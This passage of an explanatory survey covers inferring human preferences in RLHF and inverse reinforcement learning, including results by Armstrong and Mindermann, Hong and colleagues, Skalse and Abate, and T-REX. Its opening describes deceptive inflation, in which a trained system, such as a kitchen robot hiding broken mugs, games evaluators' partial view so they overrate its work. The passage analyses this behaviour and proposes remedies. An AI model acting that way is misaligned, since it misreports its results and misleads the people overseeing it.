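where G(ξ) is its true total reward. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the system to maximise G_obs.

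Suppose the kitchen robot works while its owner is out. A mug in the dishwasher is worth 10, a broken mug on the floor −20, and a broken mug hidden under the carpet −22. The owner looks only at the floor. If it is clean, they think there is a 95% chance that the mug is in the dishwasher and a 5% chance that the pieces are under the carpet, so they value a clean floor at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−22) = 8.4. Hiding the pieces raises the owner's estimate from −20 to 8.4 but lowers the true value from −20 to −22. Hiding would stop raising the estimate only if seeing a clean floor made the owner about 94% sure that there were pieces under the carpet. The robot also has little reason to carry mugs carefully, since the owner can't tell a hidden breakage from a successful delivery.

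Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system leads evaluators to overrate it more than they would the truly best policy, which makes it look better. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the system gives up real reward so that evaluators underrate it less. For example, a successful installation may produce no message, so a suspicious evaluator may think the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

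Lang and colleagues prove that if no policy both looks best and is best, any policy that looks best must show at least one of the two problems. The proof assumes that the run alone determines what the evaluator sees. The same problems arise with DPO, because it fits the same judgements.

A learner that knows what the evaluator believes can try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple cases where standard RLHF had learned a bad policy. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

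In the fourth case, the feedback didn't contain enough information. The same can happen in the kitchen. Even if the robot knows about the owner's 95% and 5%, their reactions to a clean floor tell it only that

$$0.95 \times G(\text{dishwasher}) + 0.05 \times G(\text{under the carpet}) = 8.4$$

The true values of 10 and −22 satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 16. If the values were 8 and 16, the robot should break every mug and hide the pieces. No number of further comparisons between clean and messy floors would rule out this second pair.

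As one remedy, Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy evaluations with a few laborious ones in which the evaluator sees everything. If the owner sometimes looked under the carpet before judging, the robot would learn what the owner thinks of hidden pieces. Evaluators could also question the system about what it did, but researchers don't yet know how to make sure its answers reflect the information it has.

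## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes

A learner can also misread a person when both see everything that happens. Suppose someone can stop for a prize worth 1 to them, or walk two steps further for one worth 3. They are impatient, and each extra step halves what a prize feels worth, so the later prize feels worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and they take the nearer one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that 0.9² × R is less than 1, where R is the value of the later prize, so R is below about 1.23.

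Watching for longer doesn't help. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, based on how much each prize feels worth to them, so they take the nearer prize 56% of the time. An observer who knows β can match this figure only if 0.81 × R = 0.75, and so estimates that the later prize is worth 0.93. A robot with that estimate would pick the wrong prize if it could hand over either one at once.

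An observer who also saw choices with other delays could work out the discount factor. If the later prize were only one step further away, it would feel worth 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the ratio between the two is the discount factor. But a robot that fetches prizes for this person should fetch the nearer prize if they really do care less about later pleasures, and the later one if their impatience is a mistake that they regret. The person's choices can't settle which prize to fetch, because they are the same in both cases.

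### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows. One example of a planner is perfect planning with a discount factor of 0.5. Boltzmann rationality is a similar planner that makes random mistakes.

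Suppose an observer knows how the world works and what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, because p can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So unless the observer assumes something about the planner, the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

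Even an optimal expert's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward, but observing the expert in a second environment can remove much of it. This may not help if the expert can make mistakes, because the expert's planner could ignore the reward function in every environment.

A robot that doesn't know the reward function can't choose a policy that is safe under every possible one either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and others, who showed that for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and suppose their values are 10 and 0. A policy worth 7 has a regret of 3, because it falls 3 short of the best. If every reward changes sign, the same policy is worth −7 and the best is worth 0, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10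 for any policy, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Many theorems of this kind have little practical importance because, in most of machine learning, learners choose among the countless patterns that fit the data by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method fails for inferring a person's goals. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

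They describe three absurd pairs that fit any policy, and a fourth that reverses the signs of a sensible pair. For the person who takes the nearer prize, they look like this:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How they choose | What a robot serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | The later prize (3) more than the nearer one (1) | They plan, but too impatiently | Fetch the later prize |
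| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | They follow a fixed script | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | To do exactly what they do | They take the action with the highest immediate reward | Help them take the nearer prize |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid doing what they do | They take the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop them taking the nearer prize |
| Sensible pair with both signs reversed | To avoid both prizes, especially the later one (−3 and −1) | They plan, impatiently, for the opposite of what they want | Keep both prizes away from them |

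In a talk about the result, Armstrong described the greedy explanation as the theory that every decision in our lives was the best we could have made. Assuming that people are rational can have bad consequences. For example, a program that makes this assumption and shows people manipulative adverts might conclude from the resulting sales that they love the product.

The absurd pairs are simple because a short program can make them from any other pair. Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits the person is a million bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. A few more instructions can turn the policy into a fixed script with a reward of zero, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following the script. If these instructions take 200 bits, the absurd pairs are at most 200 bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both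 signs also takes only a few more instructions. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair produces the same policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. But in a language designed so that the symbol "0" stands for the correct account of human psychology, the sensible pair would be the simplest. They call their results semi-formal because nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language.

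They also need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the absurd ones, and this part is a conjecture. They can't prove it, because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the original problem. Instead they offer three arguments:

- A sensible pair must specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The pair would have to explain why this effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
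- Judgements about what is rational depend on who makes them. They vary between cultures and between individuals, and some people change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A sensible pair therefore contains choices that the policy alone doesn't settle.
- People have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from biases.

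Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the pair with the fixed script, and favours the other two absurd pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring only a simple reward function allows the explanation that the person wants nothing, and requiring only a simple planner allows the explanation that they always do exactly what they want. A rule that both parts must be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could satisfy it by using the fixed script in half of all situations and the greedy explanation in the other half.

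### Objections to the argument

The conjecture is open to doubt, because a pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the person's policy. If human behaviour comes from goals and biased planning, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain those goals and biases. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would need that whole program plus some extra instructions.

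But a difference of a few bits is a weak reason to prefer one explanation over another. A common way of preferring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. Changing the programming language could easily shift the lengths by more than ten bits. The reversed pair is especially hard to exclude, because a program that minimises is about as short as one that maximises.

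The argument may also seem to apply to physics, where preferring simple laws has worked well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and they could equally combine an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists can test their laws by predicting new experiments, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. No further observation of behaviour can therefore tell the pairs apart, even though the pairs call for different actions from the robot.

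Speaking is also behaviour, as Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences*, so a person who says they wish they had waited for the larger prize has given the learner more behaviour to interpret. Someone following a fixed script would say those words if the script included them, and a dishonest politician's speech isn't a reliable guide to what the politician wants. To use the statement as evidence about goals, a learner has to assume that people tend to mean such things. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the reward or the planner that the learner can't deduce from observation.

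It remains unclear how many such assumptions a learner needs. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the learner generalises from them well enough to learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for this to work. For instance, Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The learner would then make serious errors in cases the labels didn't cover, and greater intelligence wouldn't prevent them.

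In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a person takes the nearer prize but is pleased when the robot fetches the later one, at least one of these signals has a bias that the other lacks. Martin acknowledges that the learner would still need some labels, though perhaps fewer. Without them, it could not tell which signal to trust. People may approve of patience, for example, because it sounds virtuous.

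People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and hope researchers can find a minimal set to give to machines.

A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want money and be judging the odds by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging the odds by his confidence. If Alice were a program, a line that calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50% would suggest the first explanation, while one that calculates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50% would suggest the second. Anyone who tried this with a human brain would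 first have to find out what its internal signals stand for.

### How wrong a human model can be

Any practical learner assumes a model of the human, and that model will be somewhat wrong. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, a reasonable model may be good enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging theorem and a reassuring one. They measure how far the model is from the real person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities:

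$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero if the model predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. In the prize example, a model with the correct reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9 predicts that the person takes the nearer prize 19% of the time. The person actually takes it 56% of the time, so the divergence is 0.333.

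The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any human model, any set of recorded actions, and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward function, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the learner's estimate of that person's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

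Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of any number from 0 to 1. Some people want high numbers and others want low ones. The learner sees a person choose 1 and infers that they want high numbers. This person actually wants low numbers, but overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they choose a number inside it less than 0.1% of the time, so the learner's model of them is almost perfect. The inference is still wrong because the only choice the learner saw was inside that interval. Nearly all of the person's further choices would fall outside it, so the learner would soon correct the mistake if it saw more of them.

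The reassuring theorem excludes such quirks by assuming that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters w. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. With ŵ for the learner's estimate, the expected squared error is then at most proportional to the divergence:

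$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(s)\big]$$

The average on the right covers only the states the person visits under their true reward. The constant c is larger when the reward influences behaviour more strongly. Halving the model's error halves the bound, so improving the model is worthwhile.

The bound can be too loose to help. Suppose the later prize must be worth between 0 and 4. As its value rises across that range, the impatient person's chance of taking the nearer prize falls only from 73% to 50%, so c is 0.0123. The bound on the squared error is about 54. The actual squared error is (3 − 0.93)², or about 4.3, and no guess in the allowed range could have a squared error above 9.

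Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid, where going up is the best move if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases cause the disasters that the discouraging theorem allows. They used three 8-by-4 grid worlds, each with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the goal's value, which it had to choose from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4.

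Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they headed for the goal even when the stopping place was closer and much safer. Others had a discount factor below the correct 0.98 and settled for the stopping place. The error in the inferred value grew as the researchers made each bias stronger, but a small bias never produced a large error.

In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner used 10,000 observations of a pilot's behaviour to infer which of 32 positions the pilot was trying to land at. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others hadn't finished learning to fly. The learner's inferences became gradually less accurate as the pilots' behaviour differed more from its model of them.

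The researchers also collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before flying far enough sideways to reach an off-centre landing pad. The learner started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into that model, the learner's estimate of the landing position improved, with no sudden failures.

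These tests are encouraging but narrow. The learner had to infer only one number each time, so it had few ways to go wrong. The researchers also improved its model of people by mixing in a policy trained on the same behaviour the learner had to explain, whereas someone building a human model from psychology has no guarantee that each change will make it more accurate.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

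Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow every possible reward function. They ask how a real person can differ from each standard human model while a learner with unlimited data still reaches the right conclusion, whatever the person's reward. Under their stricter standard, the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, while under the looser one it only needs to have the right optimal policies.

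| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking correct | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong β | Some, but they have no simple description |

A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which is harmless except in cases like the toll on the commuter's route.

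The condition for the Boltzmann model allows random mistakes in any pattern. But it excludes the person who takes the nearer prize 56% of the time when the later one is better, and the owner who hurries with the mugs four times out of five, because in both cases the most common action isn't the best one.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in all three models, even the slightest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in the opposite order. With a wrong discount factor, none of the models can guarantee an error below 0.5, at which point the two rewards are almost unrelated. The only exception is a world in which actions make no difference.

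A learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a badly wrong reward, because potential-based shaping can change a person's reward without changing their behaviour. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. If a state has a potential of Φ = 1,000, shaping adds 910 to the person's reward for entering it and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.91 these changes cancel, so the person behaves as before. But at 0.90, the penalty for leaving has a present value of only 900, so every visit seems to bring a net gain of 10. With a larger Φ, this gain could outweigh everything else. Since the person behaves the same way with or without shaping, the learner has to infer the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be badly wrong in at least one of them when evaluated at 0.90.

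Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. With β = 1, a commuter who prefers route A by 0.001 takes it 50.025% of the time, while one who prefers route B by 0.001 takes route A 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in any human model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward. They note, however, that their proof uses only people who are nearly indifferent to everything, and that such people are probably rare.

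### Whether people's errors resemble the worst cases

Hong and colleagues bound the damage a wrong discount factor can cause, while Skalse and Abate prove that no such bound exists. Both results are correct, and they do not conflict because they rest on different assumptions.

Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, which excludes the shaping example. They also measure error by the distance between reward parameters, so the two nearly indifferent commuters count as very close even though they rank the routes in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise both choices. They also object that log-concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine whether it is plausible. But Skalse and Abate's own analysis requires a guarantee for every reward function, including ones that no person is likely to have.

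The prize example has only one unknown number, and its result is what Hong and colleagues would predict. If the person's real discount factor is γ and an observer assumes it is 0.9, the observer infers that the later prize is worth 3 × (γ/0.9)².

| Person's real discount factor | Inferred value of the later prize (really 3) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.00 |
| 0.85 | 2.68 |
| 0.7 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |

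A slight error in the discount factor does little harm. A robot that could hand over either prize immediately would choose correctly unless the person's real discount factor was below 0.52. This protection would disappear if the observer could also assign any number to each square along the way.

The worst cases are real, but the danger in practice depends on whether human errors resemble them. Some probably don't, since few people overrate a trillionth of their options by a factor of a billion, or gain a fortune on entering a room and lose it on leaving. The ten Lunar Lander players made large, consistent mistakes, yet the learner's estimate improved steadily as its model of the players got better. Disasters were also rare in Freedman and colleagues' tests of misjudged options.

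Common errors can also mislead an observer. Psychologists have documented many biases that push people's choices in a consistent direction, such as overvaluing near-term rewards, overestimating one's control over chance events and underestimating inertia. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of such biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, and those errors shrank as the models improved. The impatient person's bias is a common one, yet it leads the observer to undervalue the later prize by more than two-thirds.

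Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. They could measure the error in their own experiments because they knew where the landing pad was. A robot that infers what its owner wants from everyday behaviour has no known answer to check against, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, observing more of the same behaviour wouldn't provide one.

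## Methods for learning from imperfect experts

Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's goals from their mistakes, so any method for learning from an imperfect expert has to make a further assumption. This assumption may be about the expert's bias, which of their attempts were better, how far they fall short, or how they improve with practice. Some of these assumptions are much easier to supply than others.

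### Writing a known bias into the human model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who give in to temptation. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because a day's delay always shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can. It multiplies a reward that is d days away by

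$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 now, so the person takes the $100. From a month away, the two sums feel like $3.44 and $3.23, and the larger one wins.

Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 10 and a donut at 6, and the donut shop is on the way to the cafe. At first the shop is four steps away and the cafe six, so the donut feels worth 1.2 and the meal 1.43, and she sets off for the cafe. One step from the shop, the donut feels worth 3 and the meal 2.5, and she goes in for a donut. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and would take a seven-step detour around the shop, because from the start the meal at the end of the detour feels worth 1.25 and the donut only 1.2.

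Their program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error fit a person's walks. In one test, a person ate donuts on two days out of three and took a longer route to the cafe on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred donuts and attributed the detour to random error. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, though the margin of error includes an even split.

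The detour has other explanations. The walker may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Human judges who didn't know what the walker knew attributed the walks to false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than to temptation, and Evans and colleagues' program also rated those explanations higher.

Psychology provides a long list of biases to put into such a model, but the designer still has to know which one applies. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. The designer must also decide which preference counts as what the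 person wants. Evans and colleagues use a meal's value before discounting, a normative assumption they support by checking that human judges draw similar conclusions.

### How a known bias can help

One might expect a perfectly rational expert to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often wrong. They started from the equation that defines the value of a state for an optimal agent,

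$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

and altered one part at a time. A lower γ gives an impatient person. Changing the transition probabilities T gives someone who is too optimistic or overestimates their control over chance events, and changing R gives someone who exaggerates losses. A softer version of the maximum gives Boltzmann rationality.

An expert's bias can help an observer learn what the expert values. Suppose someone can take a nearby prize worth 1 or walk two steps further for one worth between 2 and 6. A patient person with a discount factor of 0.9 always walks on, because even a prize of 2 feels worth 1.62, so the observer learns nothing more about the further prize's value. An impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5 walks on only if the further prize is worth more than 4. If the observer knows that person's discount factor,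 either choice halves the range of possible values.

In a driving simulator, Chan and colleagues had an observer watch a driver and infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had. The observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% when the driver planned only three steps ahead, but 25%, no better than a random guess, when the driver planned seven steps ahead. The seven-step driver was harder to learn from because it merged between two cars in much the same way under every reward, while the three-step driver went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed.

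In small random MDPs, seven of the eight biases tested could make behaviour more informative than a rational person's when each bias was set to its most helpful strength. Many other strengths made inference harder. All the people were simulated, and the observer knew their bias exactly.

When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their bias is known. They haven't tested whether people can do this reliably.

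Difficult decisions can be informative for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people make yes-or-no choices without knowing all the facts, greater uncertainty makes it easier to identify how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose someone throws out milk that has a 30% chance of being off. If they chose sensibly, they must mind drinking bad milk at least 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as wasting good milk. Throwing out milk that is certainly off would reveal almost nothing. The result extends to some people who don't decide optimally.

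### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by having a neural network learn the expert's planner. Because a planner could produce the same behaviour from any reward, they had to restrict it. They assumed that the expert plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the expert's reward function in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
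- The expert is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the expert.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated expert in grid worlds. Some were impatient, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner would earn if it used the inferred reward function.

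| How the learner modelled the expert | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| As optimal | 67% |
| As Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| With a planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| With a planner learned from a near-optimal starting point | 86% |
| With a planner learned without either assumption | 3% |

Learning the planner helped, but the network was only an approximate planner. When the expert was optimal, a learner with an exact planner earned 98% of the reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. An exact planner did better than the learned ones even when it wrongly assumed that the expert was optimal, as long as the expert made no random errors, which was true of five of the biased experts. When experts did make random errors, its score fell, to 9% for some of them.

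Some tasks do have known rewards, such as a game in which a researcher pays people for points. But the method then works only if a person's bias in the game carries over to the kitchen, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks. Their learner also used complete policies for 8,000 different grid worlds, more than anyone could collect from one person.

### Ranking imperfect attempts

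Someone who can't do a task well may still know which of their attempts went better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposed T-REX, which uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains a neural network to give higher total reward to the better attempt in each pair, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons of clips. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that maximises this reward.

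Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that scores the demonstrations highly, whereas T-REX looks for one that scores better-ranked demonstrations above worse ones. The reward T-REX learns can therefore favour behaviour better than any of the demonstrations. If the owner breaks three, two and one of ten mugs in three attempts and ranks those attempts from worst to best, the learner can infer that breaking none would be better still. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any single policy.

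On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In 2019 this was new for a method that had neither the true reward nor a person giving feedback throughout training. However, conditions in the robot tests were favourable, because the demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. T-REX also tolerated many errors in the ranking, and it could learn from a novice's successive attempts by assuming that later ones were better.

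Extrapolation is risky because a ranking shows which direction is better but not where to stop. If the owner's better attempts were also slower, the learned reward might keep rising as the robot slows down, even after extra care has stopped helping.

A few months later, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, clones the expert, makes the clone act more and more randomly, and ranks the less random runs higher. It assumes that the expert is better than a random policy and that more randomness makes performance worse.

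The learned reward can be wrong even when these assumptions hold. Suppose the owner hurries with four mugs out of five and carries the fifth carefully. Quick carrying is worth 7 and careful carrying 9, so the owner averages 7.4. Pushing a mug along the floor is worth 2, so a robot that chooses at random among the three averages 6. Adding randomness therefore lowers the average, as D-REX requires, but it also raises the share of careful carrying from 20% to 33%. Because careful carrying is more common in the lower-ranked runs, the learner assigns it a lower reward than hurrying and learns to hurry every time. A person who ranked the attempts by the number of broken mugs would not have caused this error.

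Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the expert. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward of any state, and f the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learned policy and the best one. If the sizes of the reward weights add up to at most 1, the learner is certain to beat the expert when

$$J(\text{best policy}) - J(\text{expert}) \;>\; f + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

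where J is the expected total reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an e of 0.05 and an f of 0.2, the expert must fall more than 1.2 short of the best policy. Poor experts are therefore easier to beat, provided that the learned reward is accurate. The hurrying owner's robot fails because its reward is inaccurate, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate e.

Later work has tried to do without rankings. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that T-REX needs an expert to supply them and that D-REX's assumption about randomness may fail in complex tasks. Both methods also finish learning the reward before they train the policy, and the policy may then reach states that no demonstration covered. The paper proposes a method that learns from experts of different abilities and infers how skilled each one is.

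### Declaring how far each expert falls short

Rankings work poorly when experts are good at different things. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead assume a given limit on how far each expert falls short of optimal. Their method keeps every reward function under which all the experts are within their limits.

Let d be the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each action in each state. With the rewards written as a list r, the policy's average reward is r · d. If expert k has shares d_k and a limit of ε_k, a reward function is feasible when

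$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every expert } k.$$

The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking them all would satisfy any limit. The conditions are linear, so a computer can search the feasible set efficiently if the transition probabilities are known.

Suppose there are three options. Ana splits her choices evenly between options 1 and 2, and Ben splits his between options 1 and 3. Each has a limit of 0.5.

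| Rewards of options 1, 2 and 3 | Ana's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | Yes |

Ana's choices alone would allow all the reward to be on option 2. Ben never chooses that option, so he would fall short by 1, which is more than his limit allows. Together, the two limits allow any rewards in which options 2 and 3 get at most ⅔ each. This still leaves a lot of ambiguity, since equal rewards are feasible and so are some under which option 2 is best.

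Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the experts over a baseline policy known to be worse. Ana and Ben together choose the three options 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Option 1 is the only one they choose more often than a random baseline would, so the method puts all the reward there.

Adding an expert never enlarges the feasible set, and shrinks it exactly when the new expert's shortfall under some previously feasible reward exceeds their limit. Kim and colleagues also prove that the truly best policy is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards if either of two conditions holds. The first is that an expert, or a mixture of experts, is close to that policy. The second is that each badly wrong reward breaks some expert's limit, which is possible even if every expert is poor. The limits must then be nearly exact, since a generous limit rules out very little.

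The feasible-set method also differs from methods that fit one reward to all the experts' behaviour at once. Suppose a good expert takes option 1 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, while many bad experts always take option 2 and have a limit of 1. Maximum entropy IRL can give the bad experts a lower β, but if there are enough of them, the fitted reward will still be higher for option 2. Under the feasible-set method, the bad experts' limits rule out nothing, and the good expert's limit means that option 2 can be better by at most 0.053.

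Kim and colleagues give a similar example in which a ranking method fails. Their example is less convincing because it omits the comparison between the good expert and the mediocre ones, which a full ranking would include.

In the first experiment, simulated experts crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved them to other squares. Each expert knew how to use only some of the portals. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal when scored by the learned reward, so 0 would be perfect.

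| What the experts knew | Feasible sets, 1 expert → 20 experts | Maximum entropy IRL, 1 expert → 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each new expert knew one more portal than the last | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| Each expert knew a different portal, and only that one | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |

The second row matters more because none of its experts was close to optimal. The feasible-set method combined what each expert knew, while maximum entropy IRL hardly improved.

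In the other experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated experts could use one tool and wrote a dummy call in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the model scored a perfect answer higher than one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 64% with one expert to 75% with five. The average was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL.

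Part of this advantage probably comes from the baseline answers. Every call in them was a dummy, so they showed the learner exactly what the experts' mistakes looked like, information that maximum entropy IRL did not have.

The limits are the hardest part to supply. If Ana's and Ben's limits were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the method would rule out putting all the reward on option 1, even if that were the truth. Experts can't be relied on to set their own limits. The owner who believes hurrying is best would declare a shortfall of zero. Someone else could test the experts on tasks with known rewards, but would have to assume that the results carry over. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching how well the learned policy performs. That requires some other way to judge performance. In their experiments, however, they set every limit to 0.1.

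### Experts who are still learning

Except for the improving novice, the experts so far have kept the same policy while the learner watched. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover what they like. In its example, a new user of a film service tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The user finds out how much they enjoyed each film, but the service sees only which films they chose.

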